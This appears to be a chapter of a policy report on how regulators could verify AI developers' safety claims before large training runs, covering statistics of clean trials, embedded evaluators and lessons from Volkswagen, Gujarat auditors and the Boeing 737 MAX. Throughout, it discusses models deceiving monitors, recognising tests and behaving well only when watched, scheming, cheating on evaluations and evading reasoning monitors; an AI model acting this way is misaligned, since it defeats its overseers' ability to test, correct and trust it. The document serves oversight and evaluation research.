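Claims that fail together are especially dangerous when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. Suppose that harm occurs only if containment and monitoring both fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 0.25% if the failures are independent, but 5%, or 20 times as high, if the same cause always defeats both. A model that has learned to deceive its monitors while it tries to escape containment could be such a cause.

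The doubts also limit how small a risk the argument can establish. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for a catastrophe is one in ten million a year. Suppose there is a 20% chance that at least one claim is false, and a one in 1,000 chance that this leads to a catastrophe within the year. The resulting risk is 0.2 × 0.001, or one in 5,000, which is 2,000 times the limit. To meet such a limit, an applicant has to show why a false claim would still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The 95% figures are judgements, so the reviewer should use the calculation to find where doubt matters most, not to measure the risk.

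### From today's model to a stronger one

Before the run, the developer can test only its earlier models, so it has to infer from them how a more capable model will behave. In the tree, this inference links a test result to a claim, and the developer may never state it. The inference assumes that the new model will resemble the old ones in every respect that matters.

A critic often cannot show in advance that the safety argument is wrong, because the model needed to test it does not exist yet. The developer's methods may also work on current models. Suppose monitors catch nearly all deception by current models because those models are bad at concealing it. The critic expects a better model to conceal more, but has to argue by analogy from weaker or specially built models. Officials may reasonably find an analogy less convincing than a clean test report. If the developer only plans to fix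 problems as they appear, the critic has no specific method to criticise.

The critic can therefore usually undercut the inference but not rebut it. A regulator that refused plans only when someone had rebutted them would approve almost any plan that relied on this step. But "the new model may be different" undercuts every plan, including the safe ones, so a regulator that always accepted this objection would never approve anything. A critic can object more usefully by naming a way the safeguard could fail and an observation that would reveal the failure. For example, a critic might say that monitoring will stop working once the model can plan an attack without writing down its reasoning. The applicant could measure that ability in its current models, and again in each version saved during the run.

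Smaller training runs provide some evidence. Suppose the applicant trained three smaller models, each with ten times the computation of the one before, and they solved one, three and five of the 40 hacking tasks. A straight line through these results predicts that the planned model will solve seven, which matches the filing and is below the limit of 12.

Now suppose that each task requires five successful steps in a row, and that the chance of completing a step rose from 50% to 60% to 70% across the three models. The expected number of tasks solved is

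40 × p^5,

where p is the chance of completing one step. This gives about one, three and seven tasks. If the tasks are independent, a model that should solve about seven will solve five or fewer nearly a third of the time, so the applicant's results fit this explanation too. But if the chance per step rises to 80% in the planned model, the expected number is 13, which is over the limit. A reviewer could ask how far the models got on the tasks they failed, because partial progress would help to distinguish the two explanations.

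Trends across many models reduce the influence of luck in any single run, but they can stop holding when a developer changes its training method. They are also hard to interpret when a model can affect the measurement. Suppose an older model deceives in 2% of attempts and monitors catch 90% of these, so the developer records a rate of 1.8%. A newer model deceives in 4% of attempts, but monitors catch only 20% of these, so the recorded rate falls to 0.8% even though deception has doubled.

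Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, that presents a training method as reducing the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The result is a good reason to consider the method, but a reviewer would need to know how much of the reduction came from less scheming and how much, if any, came from models recognising the tests or hiding their behaviour better. Even a real reduction in existing models might not carry over to a much stronger one.

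Researchers can also train deliberately flawed models, called model organisms, and see whether the safeguards detect the flaws. If a monitor misses a crude deception in a weak model, there is little reason to trust it with a strong one. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. If monitors detect all 20 flawed models in a test, their true detection rate for that kind of flaw could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also applies only to flaws like the ones researchers put in. A stronger model may develop a different-looking flaw by itself, and may be better at hiding it.

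These kinds of evidence are more useful when the planned model is only slightly stronger than the largest one tested. The applicant's forecasting record also helps, especially if it covers a similar increase in computation. But all the evidence comes from weaker models, so no amount of it can rule out a change that begins only at a higher level of capability. The applicant should show the inference from weaker models to the planned one as an assumption, in its own oval in the tree, and list the claims that depend on it.

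## Testing the developer's claims

A reviewer who only reads the plan can find a missing step in its argument, but can't tell that a plausible claim is false. Suppose the applicant writes that staff stopped 196 of 200 staged attacks within ten minutes, when the real number was 150. The reviewer would read the same sentence, in an equally logical argument, from an applicant whose staff really had stopped 196.

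Bayes' rule shows why more careful reading doesn't help:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

If a developer with a good monitoring system and one with a bad system would both write the same sentence, reading it should not make the reviewer more confident that the system is good. Suppose the reviewer then orders a new round of staged attacks, which a good system passes 95% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is good by 9.5, which raises a reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 90%.

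### Choosing the claims and the tests

No regulator can test every claim in a filing. A test is most useful when the claim is in doubt and the regulator would decide differently if it were false. The regulator could take the developer's word for how many smaller models it trained, but should test whether staff can stop the training run in time, because monitoring has to catch whatever the other safeguards miss. It is better for the regulator to choose which claims to test after the filing arrives, without telling the developer, because a developer that knew could prepare for those tests and neglect everything else.

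The tests should also be new to the developer. The reviewer can write new tasks or change the registered ones enough that a memorised answer fails. It can also take an ordinary job that the developer's staff gave an earlier model and add an opportunity to misbehave. Such tasks take a lot of work to make, but they are harder for a model to recognise as tests.

If the model runs on the developer's computers, a test usually stays secret for only one use, because the logs will record every task. The regulator could run the model on its own computers, but it would then have to protect its copy from theft.

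Each test requires a different kind of access. For the hacking tasks, the reviewer needs the saved versions of the model with full tools and without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide the skill. To check whether training rewards deception, the reviewer needs the training tasks, the model's attempts and the rewards. To test containment, the reviewer has to inspect the network, and to test monitoring, it needs permission to stage attacks without warning the staff on duty.

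Outside testers have usually had much less access. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. This let METR study the model's abilities, but METR considered it impossible to tell from such a test whether later models were behaving better or just evading OpenAI's monitoring more successfully, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

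### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the applicant claims that its model tries to get around its restrictions in fewer than one task in 10,000. The reviewer runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

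A thousand trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. Supporting the applicant's claim takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Even if staff stopped all 200 staged attacks, they might still miss 1.5% of attacks of that kind.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty thousand variants of one task aren't, because a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others too. The trials also have to resemble real use, with dangerous situations arising about as often as in real use. The graders have to catch every failure. If they catch only 40%, the reviewer needs 75,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. The reviewer must also fix the number of trials in advance and count all of them, and the model has to behave in the trials as it does in use.

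### Records, staff and the developer's own results

A similar calculation tells the reviewer how many records to check. If 5% of the developer's test records are false, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. This figure holds for a very large collection, and the probability is slightly higher for a small one. It assumes that the reviewer draws the sample from a complete list and that the developer cannot alter the records after learning which ones the reviewer has picked. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises a false record, usually by comparing it with machine logs or by repeating the test. A reviewer who recognises only half of the false records has a 78% chance of finding one in a sample of 60, and needs about 120 records to get back to 95%.

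A sample of 60 records will probably reveal widespread falsification but miss a single doctored result. If one record in 1,000 is false, the sample has only a 6% chance of including a false one. The reviewer should therefore also examine every record behind the most important claims. Finding one false record in the sample is a reason to draw a larger sample and ask how the error happened, because the true share of false records could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%.

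The regulator can learn more by repeating the developer's work on the same material. Suppose the developer's readers found eight deceptive attempts in a weekly sample of 2,000. The regulator's readers examine the same 2,000 and another 2,000 chosen at random. If they find 24 deceptive attempts in the first sample, the developer's readers are missing deception or defining it more narrowly. If they find eight in the first sample but 24 in the second, the developer probably did not choose its sample at random. If both samples were random, an excess that large would occur less than once in 250 times.

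Interviews can reveal problems that the reviewer did not know to look for. Written questions make this hard, as a METR employee explained on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. METR put written questions to companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which judged whether AI agents inside companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. METR had to justify each question in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

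A reviewer should choose whom to interview, speak to each person separately and ask open questions, such as which result surprised them most. Someone on the night shift may know better than the head of training how long it takes to stop a run. People misremember, so interviews are mainly useful for deciding which records and tests to check next.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the study, expected the cars to be clean, because US limits were stricter than European ones. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. In the California regulator's laboratory, both met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the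 Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit.

Volkswagen's software could recognise the official emissions test. During the test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. The software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and at other times it reduced them.

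The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 American cars for a software update. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after California and the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

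The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but Volkswagen kept offering other explanations for over a year. It confessed when the regulators threatened to refuse its next application. The regulators could withhold approval without proving how the software worked.

European officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and they were already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. New models have had to pass one since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. A portable analyser measures the car's emissions while it is driven in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. At first, nitrogen oxide emissions could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but the EU later reduced this allowance. It also adopted a more realistic laboratory test. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars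 already on sale, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

A manufacturer can still tune its cars to the temperatures and driving styles the road test allows. But it gains less from this than it did from making cars that recognised the old test, because the road test covers much more of the driving people do.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, and investigators could examine it once they knew what to look for. An AI model may become able to recognise tests without anyone intending it. During reinforcement learning, a model scores higher if it can infer what the scoring rewards, and its training text may include descriptions of AI tests. Engineers can't open the model and find an instruction that causes this. So a developer may report its results honestly without knowing that the model behaved differently because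 it recognised the test.

Several measurements show that models can recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random example from a test and another from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The study did not measure whether models think about this without being asked.

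Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported evaluation awareness of 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models undergoing reinforcement learning. These figures come from different models and shouldn't be read as a steady trend. Some of the experimental models searched for the files that would grade them and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which sells and carries out AI evaluations.

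The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from the OpenAI and Apollo study of training against scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls the training an early method. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, on a narrow set of situations in which the models could gain by secretly breaking rules. They then used 26 evaluations to test whether the improvement carried over to other misbehaviour, such as sabotage or deliberately doing badly on a test (Apollo Research, *All Science Papers*). These evaluations covered more than 180 environments (The Decoder, *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*).

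The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' written reasoning and decreased when they added more. At least some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The experiment did not establish how much, because editing a model's reasoning differs from putting the model in a situation it believes is real.

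The difficulty persists in more recent models. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Researchers often detect awareness by reading that reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

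This undermines the calculation for clean trials. Suppose a model recognises 20.6% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 23,800 of 30,000 clean trials provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on how often it misbehaves in that situation rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.26 in 10,000. If it recognises 90% of the trials, the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, even a million clean trials would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The reviewer usually doesn't know what share of the trials the model recognises.

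The nearest equivalent to a road test is to examine records of the model's ordinary work inside the company. A reviewer can compare how often the model breaks rules there and in formal tests. A large gap would suggest that the tests are misleading, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a capable model may suspect that someone is watching its ordinary work, or may hide what it does there too.

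METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A safer model would also misbehave less, so METR's concern is a reason to ask what else changed when the recorded misbehaviour fell, but not to refuse every model with good results.

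### Counting a model's cheating

A model may also get a score in a way the testers did not intend. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. Its estimated time horizon depended greatly on how METR treated these attempts.

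| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own results from other tests to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

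In the invented application, the choice of how to count cheating could decide whether the run continues. Suppose a saved version solves nine of the 40 hacking tasks as intended and gets the answers to six more by breaking into the scoring software. With a limit of 12, the run stays under it if cheating counts as failure, but the score rises to 15 if cheating counts as success. The higher count is arguably the right one for a test of hacking skill, because breaking into the scoring software is hacking. The applicant should register the counting rule in advance and report the result under all three treatments.

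### Promises of access from the inside

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may be dangerous while only the developer's staff use it, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Evaluation awareness makes a final round of tests even less reliable.

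In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when making decisions.

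In October, METR published a proposal for assessing alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. METR wanted a broad survey of the ways a developer's agents might misbehave and the worst plausible results. According to Mother Jones, METR said independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. This standard is more precise than "employee-like access", because some employees, such as new hires in sales, have little access that would help researchers.

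On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors would receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
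| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Samples of saved versions, the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run |
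| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, covering the monitoring systems, still depends on agreement about its scope. Transluce has six weeks for its current work and may do a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to an audit.

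### What Apollo may examine and publish

Apollo's assignment is the most detailed. It builds on four claims that, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), every developer should be able to make with confidence before continuing to develop frontier AI. The claims concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

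1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind subversion.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an agreement for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. The team will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, with its methods, conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but cannot ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

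The rule is stricter for information Apollo learns from employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

These terms are better in some respects than those for METR's June evaluation, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions in response to their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

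Limits on publication would matter less to a regulator that received the unredacted report, but limits on access would still affect it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. If OpenAI selects the models and saved versions, Apollo's findings apply only to that selection. Apollo can't use a random sample of records from one part of a run to determine how common misbehaviour was in the rest.

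Critics focused on the assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they have any substantive conversation. This could deter employees who think managers are ignoring a problem.

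Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These may contain doubts that never reach a formal report, but they also contain much private and irrelevant material, and staff might take sensitive discussions elsewhere if they knew that outsiders were reading. Searching only messages about a particular run or alarm would avoid some of these problems.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed considered the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access rather than being hired for a specific job.

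OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of a first trial, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

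In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole scope of the assessment. The account in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the access Apollo has now or the access it will get later.

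Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If a regulator had to approve the run, an inconclusive report would leave the claim unproven, and the developer would have to provide more access or evidence.

### First findings

Apollo's final report has no announced date. The first findings from embedded work at OpenAI come from an earlier exercise. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and they found several new weaknesses, some of which could have left agents' actions unmonitored (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

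OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redacted material. The exercise showed that two outsiders could find faults in three weeks that OpenAI had missed, but readers can't judge how serious the remaining faults might be.

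METR has done comparable work at Anthropic. Its list of publications includes a March 2026 report describing how one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing its reviews in October and November. But the list, which runs to early November, contains no report by evaluators embedded at Anthropic after the September pledge. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has since written a second essay on slowing AI development, describing steps the company has taken on its own.

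### Which of the applicant's claims access could settle

The applicant's claim about containment is the easiest of its four claims to verify from inside the company, because an inspector could attack the barriers and check the repairs before the run begins. The result would hold only until the applicant changed the network, and only against attackers no more skilled than the inspector. Yet none of the four assignments at OpenAI mainly involves inspecting these barriers.

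Assessors could also test most of the monitoring claim before the run by staging attacks without telling the staff on duty when to expect them. They could measure how often an alarm sounded and how long staff took to stop the run. The results would support the claim only for the kinds of attack tested, because a stronger model might misbehave in ways that nobody staged.

Apollo's first claim is close to the applicant's claim that training will not reward deception. Assessors who had the training tasks, the attempts and their rewards could disprove a claim that training never rewards deception by finding one case. They could also estimate how common rewarded deception was if they could draw their own sample from the whole run. They could do neither until the run had begun, and they might still miss some deception.

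Assessors could not verify the cyber forecast in advance, however much access they had. During the run, they could give each saved version of the model undisclosed hacking tasks to find out whether it had crossed the limit of 12. They would need to finish each round of tests before the applicant had trained the model much further.

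## Choosing reviewers and using AI to help them

Staging attacks, checking records and interviewing staff all require skilled people, many of whom work for AI developers. A regulator can hire its own reviewers, pay a private firm, or borrow the applicant's staff. With any of these options, someone involved will have a reason to be too lenient or, sometimes, too strict.

### Four ways to staff a review

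| Who reviews | Expertise | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | They see every applicant's filings, remember past decisions and can use classified information about threats | Industry pays more, so staff leave, sometimes for an applicant. Ministers may want a quick answer, and the public blames officials more for a disaster than for a delay |
| Private assessors whom the developer pays | Specialist testers who have seen several companies' models | The developer can hire somebody else next time |
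| Private assessors whom a common fund pays | The same specialists | Whoever runs the fund can favour some assessors, who may also want other work from the developer |
| Developer staff acting for the regulator | They know the model, the code and the shortcuts their colleagues took | Their employer decides their pay and promotion and wants the project finished |

Developers can pay for assessors through a common fund at about the same cost as paying them directly. But the developer no longer chooses the assessor and can't reward a favourable report with another contract. The best evidence that this matters comes from factories in India.

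### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has made factories with a high potential for pollution hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000.

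The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to follow new rules. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor the researchers had picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

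Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles and put 73% of all plants in the narrow band just below it. When the engineers measured the same pollutant at these plants, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

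About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference comes from a few very high readings at the other plants. The researchers believed those readings were genuine, but capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Plants had reason to care about an honest report because the regulator might act on it.

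The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests this change helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A higher flat fee, for example, would do little if a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor.

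### When developers pay their evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would have the largest AI developers hire their own verifiers from among licensed organisations. Under Gujarat's old system, firms also chose and paid their own licensed auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent verifiers, but a competent one may still worry about whether the developer will hire it again.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something closer to the Gujarat experiment. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough good private verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The developer would pay them through a fund run by the regulator. If their findings differed markedly, that would lead to a review. Government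 examiners would keep a share of the work. Private verifiers could check whether a developer was following its safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework was adequate.

Comparing the two verifiers should help, because the Gujarat researchers discovered the false reports by comparing two sets of measurements. But the verifier the developer chose would still want to be chosen again, even if its fees came through a fund. ARI would also require verifiers to rotate, which did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. ARI's proposed cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from one developer would be hard to set. A verifier that worked for five developers at equal fees and had no other business would get 20% of its revenue from each. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may be easier in an industry with few firms, but having few clients also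 makes each one more important to a verifier.

Repeating an assessor's work is harder in AI than in pollution control. An engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later. A second AI assessor can rerun a hacking test or time another staged attack, but has no instrument to measure whether an argument about deception is sound. Random re-checks also work best against assessors who are habitually dishonest. If the regulator repeats 20% of an assessor's findings, it has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten skewed findings, but only a 20% chance of repeating the skewed one if the assessor has skewed only the finding that decides the case. The regulator should therefore repeat the decisive tests every time and sample the rest.

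An assessor can also refuse payment. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and free use of them. METR still depends on developers to grant that access. Its report on the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), acknowledged that the investigators had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Assessors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

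Developers can also influence who assesses their plans. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the teams it invited in November. A regulator could let an applicant object to a particular assessor, for example because the person recently worked for a rival, but the regulator should decide whether the objection is reasonable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The employees knew the aircraft far better than the agency did, but they worked for a company that was in a hurry to sell it.

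The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only if two kinds of sensor detected the problem. It could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

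Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds. Boeing extended the software to cover them, increased the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees and removed one of the two sensor conditions. A single faulty sensor could now make the software push the nose down soon after take-off, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment covering these changes, and the FAA eventually left approval of the system to Boeing's own staff. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, because it believed the software would hardly ever operate.

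On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar fault, killing 157. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Quite a few people knew part of the problem beforehand:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found that at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.
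- In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could make the system dangerous.
- FAA flight-test staff knew that the software now worked at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key certification engineers, and the officials who decided what training pilots needed, did not.
- Boeing's chief technical pilot found out about the low-speed change in November 2016 and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, although a jury later acquitted the chief pilot of fraud.

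Employees acting for the FAA also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and give them advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot, and the FAA must check certain assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical features. But in 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's new arrangements still left room for retaliation against these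 employees.

Developer staff could do similar work for an AI regulator, and for some tests they may be the only people who know how. The regulator would need to approve them individually and speak to them without their managers present. It should not delegate any decision that depends on how people or models will behave in an emergency. If the invented applicant gave its model new tools halfway through the run, or removed a safeguard, the old assessment should lapse and the regulator would need to see a new one.

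### How much expertise governments have

A regulator that supervises private assessors or developer staff needs some people who could do the work themselves. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, but it tests models by agreement with developers and can't reject one. The European AI Office has legal powers over models on the market. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and policy officers, and many staff worked on matters other than frontier models.

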